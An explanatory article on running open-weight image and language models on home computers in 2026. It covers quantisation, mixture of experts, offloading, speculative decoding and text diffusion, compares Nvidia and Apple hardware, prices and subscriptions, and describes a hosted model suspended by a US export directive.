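Some open image models are large. Tencent's HunyuanImage-3.0 has 80 billion parameters, so it takes up 40 GB at 4 bits, more than an RTX 5090 can hold. It is built around a language model and is autoregressive, meaning that it draws pictures token by token. Other autoregressive models are much smaller, so this method doesn't seem to require a large model. DeepSeek's Janus-Pro has 7 billion parameters and scored 0.80 on GenEval, just behind Z-Image-Turbo's 0.82. GLM-Image, which combines an autoregressive model with a diffusion model, has 16 billion parameters, according to The Decoder.

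Several of the largest image systems do more than draw a picture from a prompt. HunyuanImage-3.0 also understands images and text. WeGen2, which has 61 billion parameters, keeps prompts, reference images and its own earlier pictures in one context, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent’s WeChat Vision Researchers Introduce 61-Billion-Parameter WeGen2 Model*. MiniMax made H3-Image by removing the part of its video model H3 that handles sound, so much of H3-Image's size probably comes from being built for video. FLUX.2 dev fits this account less well, because it mainly generates and edits pictures, yet its generator has 32 billion parameters. But in Black Forest Labs' tests, the 5.6-billion-parameter Klein rated above FLUX.2 pro, the hosted model of the same generation as FLUX.2 dev, which suggests that FLUX.2 was larger than it needed to be.

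Text encoders narrow the size gap between image and language models but don't close it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the encoder had 0.12 billion parameters, about an eighth of the total. In FLUX.2 dev, it has 24 billion of the 56 billion parameters, and in MOSS-Image it is almost twice as large as the generator. Much of the recent progress in following complicated prompts may therefore come from the language models inside image systems. Even with its encoder, FLUX.2 dev is less than a thirteenth the size of Hy4 preview. The encoder runs only once per picture, so it doesn't have to share the graphics card's memory with the generator. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out graphics processors, says FLUX.2 dev needs about 19 GB of video memory at 4 bits if the main processor runs the text encoder.

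Video models have a harder task than image models, because they have to learn how things move as well as how they look, but they are still much smaller than the leading language models. MiniMax published the weights of H3 in August 2026, and 爱范儿's *实测 MiniMax H3 Image* (2026) calls it the first open video model to match the state of the art. Removing the sound from H3 left H3-Image, which has 33.1 billion parameters. Other open video models are smaller. Alibaba's Wan 2.2 comes in a 5-billion-parameter version that Thunder Compute says runs in about 8 GB of video memory, and a version with 14 billion active parameters that needs 40 GB or more for its best output.

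Video models need far more arithmetic than image models. Suppose a short clip has 20 times as many tokens as a picture. Most of the arithmetic then grows 20-fold, but the arithmetic for attention grows 400-fold. If attention made up the same proportion of the arithmetic as it does in Z-Image, the clip would take about 72 times as long as the picture. For someone with a gaming PC, the wait is likely to be a bigger problem than the number of parameters.

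Many jobs don't need a large language model. The 4-billion-parameter language model in Z-Image only has to read a prompt and pass on its meaning, and it does this well enough for Z-Image to be one of the better open image models. If language models need their size to store facts and carry out long tasks, a small one should also suffice for short jobs where the user supplies the facts, such as summarising a letter or sorting messages by topic. It should struggle to answer obscure questions from memory or to work unattended on a large program.

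## Ways to run a larger language model on a home computer

A language model has to fit in memory, and the speed at which it generates text depends on how many gigabytes the processor reads for each token. Users can shrink the weights, keep some of them in slower memory, or generate several tokens each time the weights are read. Developers can also build models that need fewer weights per token.

### Quantisation

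Quantisation reduces the model's size and the bytes read per token by the same factor, so going from 16 bits per weight to 4 could make text generation up to four times as fast.

The program splits the weights into small groups, for example of 64. In each group it finds the lowest and highest weight and divides the range between them into equal steps. Four bits can express 16 different codes, which gives 15 steps. The program stores the nearest code for each weight. For the group as a whole it stores the size of a step (the scale) and the lowest weight (the offset). To use the model, it calculates

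weight ≈ scale × code + offset.

If a group of four weights ranges from −0.30 to 0.60, the scale with 4-bit codes is 0.90 ÷ 15 = 0.06. With 2-bit codes, which allow only three steps, it is 0.90 ÷ 3 = 0.30.

| Original weight | 4-bit code | Restored weight | 2-bit code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0.22 | 9 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.30 |
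| 0.60 | 15 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.60 |

The largest rounding error is 0.02 at 4 bits and 0.08 at 2 bits. An unusually large weight widens the gaps between the values available to its whole group, so smaller groups are more accurate, but they require storing more scales and offsets. If 64 weights share a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, those add half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model uses 4.5 bits per weight.

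In *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon*, Yemets, Yaroshevych and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of inference optimizations on LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. The model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, have a margin of error of 0.8 points.

| Version | Size | Apple M2 Pro | Apple M3 Ultra | MMLU |
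|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 17.5 GB | does not fit | 140 tokens/s | 55.9 |
| 8-bit | 9.3 GB | 79 tokens/s | 193 tokens/s | 55.7 |
| 6-bit | 7.2 GB | 93 tokens/s | 198 tokens/s | 56.0 |
| 4-bit | 5.1 GB | 129 tokens/s | 232 tokens/s | 54.0 |

Storing the model's weights at eight or six bits did not measurably reduce its score, and storing them at four bits reduced it by about two points. According to the speed formula, the 4-bit version should be 84% faster than the 8-bit one. It was 64% faster on the M2 Pro, 38% on an RTX 4090 and only 20% on the M3 Ultra, probably because fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time when memory is fast.

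A single test can miss serious damage, though. Yemets and colleagues also tried a more elaborate 4-bit method, which transforms the weights before rounding them. Versions made this way scored close to other 4-bit versions on MMLU but lost 10 to 12 points on IFBench, which tests instruction following.

The loss is much larger at around 2 bits per weight. GLM-5.3 is a 744-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3* (2026) compares several compressed versions with the original. The agreement column below apparently shows how often a version's most likely next token matches the original's. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in real text, so lower is better. The bits per weight are calculated from the file sizes.

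| Unsloth's label | File size | Bits per weight | Agreement | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit | 684 GB | 7.4 | 96.6% | 2.68 |
| 4-bit | 467 GB | 5.0 | 94.3% | 2.70 |
| 3-bit | 343 GB | 3.7 | 88.9% | 2.91 |
| 2-bit | 239 GB | 2.6 | 78.5% | 3.74 |
| 1-bit | 217 GB | 2.3 | 72.6% | 4.61 |

The labels understate the average number of bits per weight because some weights in each file are stored with more bits than the label indicates. The "1-bit" version is only 9% smaller than the "2-bit" version and is noticeably worse.

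In a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, the 2-bit version would prefer a different token from the original in about 2,000 places. Some of those changes will be harmless, since most sentences can continue in several ways, but others will be errors. Unsloth's evidence that even the 1-bit version is usable is a small Snake game that version wrote, which is a short and very familiar task. At 2 bits, GLM-5.3 probably won't match the model's published test scores.

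### Mixture of experts

An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process each token. In a mixture of experts, the developer splits a large part of each layer into many blocks, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token, and the program uses only the few with the highest scores. Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 of them plus one that every token shares, according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token.

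The next token may need different experts, so the computer has to store all of them, although it reads only a few at a time. GLM-5.3 has about 40 billion active parameters. At 2.5 bits per weight, it needs

744 × 2.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 232 GB of memory

and reads

40 × 2.5 ÷ 8 = 12.5 GB per token.

The table compares its speed limits with those of an ordinary model of the same size, leaving out the KV cache.

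| Memory bandwidth | 744 billion active | 40 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| 80 GB/s (ordinary RAM) | 0.3 tokens/s | 6 tokens/s |
| 800 GB/s (fast unified memory) | 3.4 tokens/s | 64 tokens/s |

The design makes the difference between an unusable model and a fairly fast one, provided that the computer has 232 GB of memory.

In practice the speed is well below these limits. When Unsloth compared GLM-5.2, which has the same size and architecture as GLM-5.3, with two hosted models, the 1-bit version ran at about 21.6 tokens per second on a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip and 256 GB of memory. That chip has a bandwidth of about 800 GB/s, so the model reached about a third of its limit. Pauses between jobs explain part of the shortfall. The limit is also too high, because it assumes that the active weights have the average number of bits. Atomic Chat's *How to Run GLM-5.3 Locally* describes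 a compressed version in which the router and the shared expert keep high precision and the other experts take most of the compression. Every token uses the shared expert, so generating a token requires reading more bytes than the average suggests.

Some speed is lost because the software was written for servers and first sorts the tokens of many users by expert, which is unnecessary for a single user's token. Yemets and colleagues wrote a simpler routine for this case that made generation 3% to 12% faster on four Apple chips.

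### Offloading

Offloading keeps part of a model in slower memory. It doesn't change the weights, so the answers are as good as before, but the time per token becomes

GB in fast memory ÷ fast bandwidth + GB in slow memory ÷ slow bandwidth.

The part of a model left in ordinary memory soon takes up most of the processing time. Suppose an RTX 5090 holds 30 GB of a 35 GB model without experts, and the other 5 GB stay in ordinary memory at 80 GB/s. For each token, the card needs 17 milliseconds for its part, and the main processor needs 63 milliseconds, almost four fifths of the total, for the remaining seventh of the weights. This limits the speed to about 13 tokens per second, compared with 51 if the card could hold the whole model.

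A mixture of experts suits offloading better, because the program can keep the weights used for every token on the graphics card and the rest in ordinary memory. If 5 GB of the 12.5 GB that GLM-5.3 reads per token are these shared weights, putting them on an RTX 5090 raises the limit from 6 to about 10 tokens per second, even though the card holds only a small part of the model.

Kapernikov's *Glm 5 How To Run Locally Guide* describes running the earlier GLM-5, which has the same number of parameters, at 2 bits on a single graphics processor. The model generated about 3.1 tokens per second and took around an hour to write a web page. The guide doesn't name the processor, but most of the weights were probably in ordinary memory, because no consumer card can hold more than a fraction of a 2-bit file of this size.

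Few home computers have enough ordinary memory for this. A gaming PC with a 12 GB card and 32 GB of RAM might be able to hold 40 GB of GLM-5.3 in memory and would have to leave over 190 GB on its disk. If the PC keeps the shared parts in memory and the model uses all the other experts equally often, the PC reads about 6.4 GB from the disk for every token. At 7 GB/s that takes 0.9 seconds, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about two and a half hours.

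A model may also need offloading on a machine that meets its advertised memory requirement. According to Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters runs at 3 bits on machines with 128 GB. But the same page lists the original at 642 GB and the 3-bit version as 76% smaller, or about 154 GB. A machine with 128 GB of RAM would need a graphics card or its disk for the rest.

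### Speculative decoding

A language model can check several tokens in one pass, just as it can read a prompt in parallel. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. If most guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens for one reading of its weights. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, describes the steps:

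1. The draft model writes a few tokens, for example four, one after another. The program records the probability q that the draft model gave to each.
2. The large model processes all four in one pass and calculates its own probability p for each of them.
3. The program goes through the four tokens in order. It always accepts a token if p is at least as large as q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p ÷ q.
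4. At the first rejection, the program discards the remaining guesses and picks a replacement. It chooses only among tokens that the large model considers likelier than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference p − q. If it accepts all four guesses, it adds a fifth token from the large model's probabilities.

This procedure gives every token exactly the probability it would have if the large model generated the text alone. Suppose the draft model gives "cat" a probability of 80% and "dog" 20%, while the large model gives each 50%. The program drafts "cat" 80% of the time and accepts it with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.8, so "cat" comes out 50% of the time. It drafts "dog" 20% of the time and always accepts it. In the remaining 30% of cases, it rejects "cat" and replaces it with "dog", which brings "dog" to 50% as well.

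Chordiya compared about 9,200 tokens written with a draft model to as many written without one and found no statistical difference. However, the guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. On the Apple software in these tests, a model's scores shifted slightly depending on how many tokens it processed at once, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

Speculative decoding needs some extra memory for the draft model. Its gain in speed is roughly

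tokens per round × time for one ordinary token ÷ (drafting time + checking time).

Developers of these methods have reported speedups of two to six times, mostly on data-centre processors. Three studies from 2026 found much smaller gains on consumer machines. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (Fonał, 2026) tested an 11-billion-parameter Polish model and found that the speedup depended heavily on the text.

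| Study | Machine | Large model | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chordiya, best case | Apple laptop | 3 billion, 16-bit | +61% |
| Chordiya | Apple laptop | 7 billion, 4-bit | −48% |
| Yemets and colleagues, six methods | M2 Pro and M3 Ultra | 4 billion, 4-bit | −3% to −34% |
| Yemets and colleagues | RTX 4090 | 8 billion, 4-bit | −22% to −43% |
| Fonał | Apple computer | 11 billion | up to +70% on repetitive text, no gain on varied instructions |

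The losses have several causes. In one of Chordiya's tests, the draft model took 18 milliseconds per token and the "large" model only 13.6, so drafting could not save any time. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the software read the weights again for each guess when it checked two to seven tokens. Checking five tokens took 165 milliseconds, almost four times as long as writing one. Rereading the weights defeats the purpose of drafting, but the fault is in the software rather than the hardware. Yemets and colleagues wrote a better checking routine for Apple chips, and an 8-billion-parameter model that had gained nothing from drafting became 13% faster with it.

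How much drafting helps also depends on the conversation. Yemets and colleagues used prompts of almost 1,800 tokens and answers of about 60, and drafting doesn't speed up reading the prompt. A user who asks for long programs would benefit more, because the answers are long and code is repetitive.

These results don't rule out larger gains for slower models, since all the large models tested were small enough to run quickly already. When a model takes half a second to generate each token, drafting adds little time in comparison. But the method also needs spare computing power, and a PC without a graphics card has very little. By Solmaz's formula, a processor that performs one trillion operations per second and reads memory at 80 GB/s becomes compute-bound at about three tokens per pass with 4-bit weights. Checking more tokens per pass takes proportionally longer.

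### Smaller attention caches

In a long conversation, the KV cache can take up more memory than the weights. Yemets and colleagues calculated its size at 16 bits for several small models. For 32,768 tokens, Qwen3-4B would need about 4.8 GB, more than twice as much as its weights at 4 bits. Gemma 3 4B would need only 0.8 GB because just 5 of its 34 layers cache the whole text, while the other 29 cache at most the last 1,024 tokens. Granite-4.0-H-Micro, which uses attention in only 4 of its 40 layers, would need 0.3 GB.

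These savings depend on the model's design, but users can shrink a finished model's cache in other ways, such as by quantising the cache. Unsloth says that storing each number in about 5 bits instead of the usual 16 lets the same amount of memory handle texts 3.2 times as long.

Another way to shrink the model's cache is to delete the entries that seem least important. Yemets and colleagues removed three quarters of Qwen3-4B's cache after a prompt of 4,096 tokens. The whole task, including a 256-token answer, then ran 1.6 to 1.75 times as fast on three Apple machines but slightly slower on an RTX 4090. They didn't measure the effect on the answers, and a deleted entry may matter for a later question. Choosing which entries to keep also takes working memory, which in some cases more than doubled peak memory use with a prompt of only 512 tokens.

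A third way is for the program to keep the cache between a user's messages instead of processing the whole conversation again each time. This saves time rather than memory and carries no such risk. By the ninth message, it had reduced the total waiting time by 57%.

### Distillation into small models

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The large model, called the teacher, processes many texts, and the training program adjusts the small model until it assigns similar probabilities to each possible next token. If the developer can see only the teacher's finished answers, the small model can learn from those instead. Most home users download an already distilled model rather than train one themselves.

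Distillation reduces the number of parameters. Going from 70 billion to 7 billion cuts the memory needed at 4 bits from 35 GB to 3.5 GB and raises the maximum speed tenfold. But the result is a different model, and Chordiya notes that it is not guaranteed to match the large model's probabilities. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, the small model also has room for only a tenth as many facts, so it should imitate the large model's style and methods more easily than its knowledge of obscure subjects.

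### Text diffusion

Text diffusion applies the method of image generators to language. In June 2026 Google released DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model that it made by retraining Gemma 4 26B A4B. It writes blocks of 256 tokens in the following way:

1. The program fills a block with 256 random tokens.
2. The model processes the whole block together with the user's prompt and predicts a token for every position.
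3. The program keeps the predictions the model is most certain of and replaces the others with new random tokens.
4. The model processes the block again. It can still change its mind about tokens that the program kept earlier.
5. The program stops when the model is almost certain of the whole block and two predictions in a row are identical, or after 48 passes at most. It then adds the block to the KV cache and starts the next one.

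A block averages about 12 passes, so the model produces roughly 20 tokens per pass. Google found that a pass takes 3.2 times as long as ordinary Gemma 4 takes to produce one token. The card does 256 times as much work in that time, mostly with arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives the following test scores, and speeds for one user on an H100 data-centre processor. The middle column shows DiffusionGemma writing token by token, which it can still do.

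| | DiffusionGemma | DiffusionGemma, token by token | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 204 (303 with drafting) |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2026) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Customer service with tools (Tau2 Retail) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |

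DiffusionGemma is about seven times as fast as ordinary Gemma 4, and almost five times as fast as Gemma 4 with drafting. It matches Gemma 4 on easy maths but does clearly worse on hard problems. On AIME it scores 19 points lower, but regains 15 of those points when it writes token by token, so most of the loss comes from writing many tokens at once rather than from weaker mathematical knowledge. This may be because the model chooses each token in a pass without information about the others it is choosing in that pass. Google also says that training for speed made DiffusionGemma's reasoning shorter than is best for its scores.

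O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) report that DiffusionGemma generates more than 700 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 and fits in 18 GB of video memory when quantised, but they recommend ordinary Gemma 4 for the best quality. Google's documentation says the model is meant for a single local user, because a busy server already keeps its arithmetic units occupied. In Google's tests, ordinary Gemma 4 overtook DiffusionGemma in total output at around 32 simultaneous requests.

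O'Donoghue and Flennerhag warn that Apple computers may gain less because their arithmetic is slower relative to their memory bandwidth. A PC without a graphics card would lose speed. One pass needs 2 × 3.8 billion × 256 ≈ 2 trillion operations, which would take about two seconds at one trillion per second and give 10 tokens per second. Ordinary Gemma 4 at 4 bits reads 1.9 GB per token and could reach 42 tokens per second on the same PC.

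### Which techniques work together

Quantisation, mixture of experts and offloading work well together. At 16 bits, GLM-5.3 takes up almost 1,500 GB, and the computer has to read 80 GB per token even though the model uses only some of its experts for each one. Quantising the model to 2.5 bits reduces both figures by a factor of more than six, and offloading lets a machine with a small graphics card run the quantised model. Shrinking the KV cache then leaves room for longer texts.

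Drafting and text diffusion work less well with a mixture of experts, because different tokens need different experts. When DiffusionGemma processes 256 tokens, it reads about 84 experts per layer instead of 8, and Google measured a 4.3-fold increase in the time for this part of the model. Checking drafted tokens has the same problem on a smaller scale. Drafting also helps less when the model is quantised. On the M2 Pro, Qwen3-4B wrote 21 tokens per second at 16 bits and 57 at 4 bits without drafting. With DFlash, which drafts using a small diffusion model, it wrote around 20 per second at both precisions.

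Someone with a fixed amount of memory also has to choose between a large model with few bits per weight and a smaller one with more. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. At 6 bits per weight, it needs 240 GB and reads 13.5 GB per token, almost the same as GLM-5.3 at 2.5 bits. Unsloth's agreement figures don't show which of the two would give better answers, because they compare each compressed model only with its own original.

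With any of these techniques, the computer must still store all of a model's weights where it can read them quickly. Even at exactly one bit per weight, GLM-5.3 would need 93 GB, nearly three times the memory of an RTX 5090. Offloading makes room for the model but slows it down, and distillation replaces it with a smaller one.

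## What home computers run today, and who gains from it

Nearly every home computer can run some open-weight models, and its memory largely determines which ones. The table lists a suitable image model and language model for each of five kinds of machine in late 2026. "About" marks an estimate rather than a measurement, and the prices for the two PCs cover only the graphics card.

| Machine | Price | Image model, time per picture | Language model, speed |
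|---|---|---|---|
| Recent phone | no extra cost | Stable Diffusion 1.5, under 12 seconds | 3 billion parameters at 4 bits, about 23 tokens/s |
| Laptop with 16 GB (Apple M3) | no extra cost | Z-Image-Turbo, about 160 seconds | Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits, 39 tokens/s |
| PC with 8–12 GB of video memory | about $700 to $950 | Z-Image-Turbo, 6 to 7 seconds | 8 billion parameters at 4 bits, at most 149 tokens/s |
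| PC with 24–32 GB of video memory (RTX 5090) | about $4,700 | Z-Image-Turbo, about 4 seconds | GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion) at 6 bits, 151 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio with 128–512 GB of unified memory | $4,000 (96 GB) to $9,500 (512 GB) in 2025 | Z-Image-Turbo, about 20 to 30 seconds | GLM-5.2 (744 billion) at about 2.3 bits, 22 tokens/s |

Rathnayaka, Waschkowski and Wesemann (2026) measured the laptop's language speed in *BaseRT*. They work for a company that makes its own program for running models on Apple chips, so their figures for two rival programs are safer to use. On an M3 chip with 16 GB of memory, llama.cpp generated 39 tokens per second and Apple's MLX generated 44. The M3 reads memory at 100 GB/s, so a phone that reads at 60 GB/s should manage about 60% of the llama.cpp speed, or 23 tokens per second.

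Slightly more memory makes a big difference. On an M4 Pro chip with 24 GB, the same two programs ran Qwen3-30B-A3B at 81 and 83 tokens per second. This mixture-of-experts model has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It is ten times the size of the laptop's model and ran twice as fast.

The picture times for Macs are rougher estimates. The M4 Pro processed a prompt with the 3-billion-parameter Llama at about 900 tokens per second, or 5.8 trillion operations per second. An 8-pass picture needs about 460 trillion operations, so it would take about 80 seconds. The M3 has half as many graphics cores and would need about twice as long, while the M3 Ultra in a 2025 Mac Studio would need 20 to 30 seconds. That Mac Studio costs up to ten times as much as a mid-range graphics card but generates pictures more slowly than a gaming laptop. Newer Macs should be several times faster, judging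 by Apple's own comparison of the M5 with the M4.

A PC with a 12 GB card can also run a larger model than the 8-billion-parameter one in the table. Gemma 4 26B A4B takes up about 14 GB at 4 bits, so the card could hold most of it and leave a few gigabytes of experts in ordinary memory. Each token uses so few of the experts that the theoretical limit is still over 100 tokens per second.

At the top end, a 512 GB Mac Studio can hold the 467 GB version of GLM-5.3, whose quality is close to the original's. The machine must read about 25 GB of data for each token, so the M5 Ultra's bandwidth allows at most 48 tokens per second. If it reaches a third of that limit, as the older machine did with GLM-5.2, it will generate about 16 tokens per second and take about ten minutes to produce 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

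### Nvidia against Apple

*Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026), from Bahçeşehir University in Istanbul, is the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of expensive home machine. Javat and Kazakov tested six Nvidia graphics processors, from a laptop chip with 4 GB of memory to the RTX 5090, and six Apple machines, from an M1 with 8 GB to an M3 Ultra with 96 GB. They gave each model prompts of about 16, 300 and 496 tokens and had it write exactly 256 tokens. For each test, they did two untimed runs to warm up the processor, then averaged three timed runs.

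The Apple machines ran the three larger models at 4 bits. The RTX 5090 can't hold the two largest at 4 bits, so Javat and Kazakov tested them on it both compressed further to fit and at 4 bits with about a quarter of the model in ordinary memory. The figures are in tokens per second.

| Model | RTX 5090 (32 GB) | M3 Ultra (96 GB) | M4 Pro (64 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, 16-bit | 265 | 155 | |
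| GLM-4.7-Flash, 30 billion (3 active) | 151 at 6 bits | 55 | 54 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 46.5 at 3 bits, 2.3 offloaded | 13.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion (3 active) | 76 at 2 bits, 4.7 offloaded | 49 | 52 |

The RTX 5090 is clearly faster than the Macs for models of up to about 30 billion parameters. It ran GLM-4.7-Flash almost three times as fast as the M3 Ultra, even though it had to read more bits per weight. For models of 70 to 80 billion parameters, the Macs are faster at 4 bits per weight. A user who accepts 2 or 3 bits still gets more speed from the RTX 5090, but with some loss of quality that Javat and Kazakov did not measure. They tested nothing between 30 and 70 billion parameters. By the memory formula, the card should hold about 50 billion parameters at 4.5 bits per weight, so it is probably faster up to roughly that size.

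The offloading result for Qwen3-Next seems to understate how fast the model can run. The model has only 3 billion active parameters, so if 28% of it sits in ordinary memory, the computer should need about 6 milliseconds per token to read that part. The measured speed works out at more than 200 milliseconds per token. Javat and Kazakov blame the connection between the graphics card and the rest of the computer, but slow memory or a slow connection can hardly explain such a large gap. The software probably handled this model badly, and a better setup might be many times faster.

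The cheaper M4 Pro ran Qwen3-Next slightly faster than the M3 Ultra, despite having a third of the memory bandwidth. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which uses every weight for every token, the M3 Ultra was 2.6 times as fast as the M4 Pro. Javat and Kazakov suspect that the link between the M3 Ultra's two halves adds a delay whenever a token needs experts from both. Whatever the cause, someone who mainly wants to run mixture-of-experts models may gain little from the more expensive chip unless they need its memory.

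The tests favour Apple in one respect, because their longest prompt had only 496 tokens and Macs are weaker at the arithmetic needed to read prompts. Rathnayaka and colleagues found that the M4 Pro with 24 GB read a 2,048-token prompt at 600 to 720 tokens per second with Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, an 8,000-token document would take 11 to 13 seconds to read before the answer begins.

Javat and Kazakov also report that the M3 Ultra produced up to 23 times as many tokens per joule as the RTX 5090, but they measured this only with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and omitted the detailed results. Apple's chips certainly use less power, but an advantage this large is hard to believe. The RTX 5090 was also 1.7 times as fast, so it must have drawn about 39 times as much power. Even if the RTX 5090 drew its maximum of 575 watts, the M3 Ultra would have used only 15 watts, which is very little for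 a desktop chip with 60 graphics cores. The two readings also came from different tools, Nvidia's energy counter and Apple's power monitor, which may not cover the same components.

The difference in energy use hardly affects a home user's electricity bill. At 575 watts and 151 tokens per second, the RTX 5090 uses about 1.1 kilowatt-hours to generate a million tokens, which costs around 20 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Heat, noise and battery life are better reasons to prefer the Mac.

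### How many people own such machines

In Valve's November 2026 survey of Steam users, 35.01% of machines had 8 GB of video memory, 20.81% had 12 GB, 17.07% had 16 GB and 2.32% had 24 GB, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). About three quarters of the surveyed machines have enough video memory for a good small image model, and roughly one in forty can comfortably hold a 30-billion-parameter language model in video memory.

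These figures are not very reliable. The 16 GB share fell by more than nine percentage points in a month, while the 8 GB and 12 GB shares each rose by about eight. Gamers don't replace their graphics cards that quickly, and TechPowerUp points out that Valve's list of individual card models shows no such movement. TechPowerUp suggests a reporting bug, while Digital Foundry suspects a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory. In the summer, HotHardware suspected that Steam was inflating the 16 GB figure by counting memory that built-in graphics chips share with the computer. If Steam has stopped counting it, the November numbers are more accurate than the earlier ones, but Valve has not confirmed a change.

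The survey covers only Steam users who agree to take part, and it gives shares rather than numbers of people. It also shows little about Macs, because many Mac owners don't play games on their computers. Windows had 93.57% of the machines and Linux 4.18%, which leaves just over 2% for Apple. Apple doesn't publish how many Macs it sells with 128 GB of memory or more, but at its prices they must be rare in homes.

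### Prices and the memory shortage

Graphics cards became much more expensive in 2026. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, attributed the high prices in August to a lack of discounts and the rising cost of video memory. Connor (2026), in *GPU prices are now 28% above MSRP on average*, reported price tracking from ten countries which showed that cards sold in September for an average of 28% more than their list prices, and the RTX 5090 for 136% more. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999, so that markup put it at about $4,700. The average markup would put the RTX 5070, which launched at $549, at about $700.

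TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found in its update for the last quarter that prices had continued to rise, by 35% in three months. Some of that increase came before September, but if all of it had come afterwards, an RTX 5070 would now cost about $950. Prices are unlikely to fall soon. Digital Foundry mentions that Nvidia has apparently cancelled an improved version of its current cards and may delay the next generation.

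The shortage affects people who run language models more than those who run image models. An 8 GB graphics card is enough for Z-Image-Turbo, and many people already own one. Someone who wants a better language model has to buy more fast memory, which has risen in price.

### Local use compared with a subscription

Maple AI charges $20 a month for access to several leading open-weight models. An RTX 5090 costs as much as almost 20 years of that subscription, and a 512 GB Mac Studio, at its 2025 price, as much as almost 40. The hosted models are also larger than any that fit on an RTX 5090. An RTX 5070 costs as much as three to four years of the subscription, and many buyers want one for games anyway.

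Subscriptions cap usage, so the cost comparison changes for very heavy users. Suppose an RTX 5090 lasts three years and generates 151 tokens per second. If it runs for one hour a day, the card alone costs $7.90 per million tokens. If it runs around the clock, the card costs 33 cents per million, plus about 20 cents for electricity. Rathnayaka and colleagues correctly describe local use as a fixed cost with almost nothing to pay per query, but they leave out that most home machines would seldom be busy. A hosting company spreads the cost of its processors over many customers.

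Generating images at home is a better bargain than generating text. A gaming PC that takes 7 seconds per picture can make about 500 in an hour for a few cents' worth of electricity. Someone who tries hundreds of variations before choosing one may save a good deal over a service that charges per picture.

### What users get besides lower fees

Privacy is the most obvious benefit, because the provider of a hosted model can change its rules about keeping what users type. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A doctor who summarises patient notes on a local model doesn't need to rely on such a policy. This protection ends if the user connects the model to web search or another online tool, because the queries then leave the machine.

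A local model also works without an internet connection, for example on a ship, in a secure building or during a network failure. Rathnayaka and colleagues add that it avoids the delay of sending a request to a data centre, which they put at up to hundreds of milliseconds. That helps with short exchanges and with controlling robots. With a long document, though, a home machine's slow reading of the prompt adds far more time than this saves.

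Owners of the weights can adapt a model to their own needs by training it further. Low-rank adaptation, a popular method for doing this cheaply, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction. If W is the table of weights in one part of the model, the adapted model uses

W + B × A

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. In Z-Image, whose width is 3,840, a square table W holds 3,840 × 3,840 ≈ 14.7 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together hold only about 123,000, less than 1% as many. The training program needs far less memory than it would to adjust every weight, and the correction is a small file that people can share. Artists use such files to give an image model a particular drawing style.

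Researchers need the weights so they can examine the numbers inside a model, change some of them and observe the effect. Other researchers can then repeat the experiment on exactly the same model years later. Yemets and colleagues, for instance, could measure the damage compression does only because they had the weights.

People can adapt or study a model on a rented server instead of a powerful home computer, but they need their own hardware for full privacy and offline use.

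### A hosted model withdrawn for 19 days

In June 2026 an order from the US government cut off every user of two leading hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only selected cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. On 12 June the company received an export control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive. The government did not publish the order, according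 to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The directive did not apply to Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

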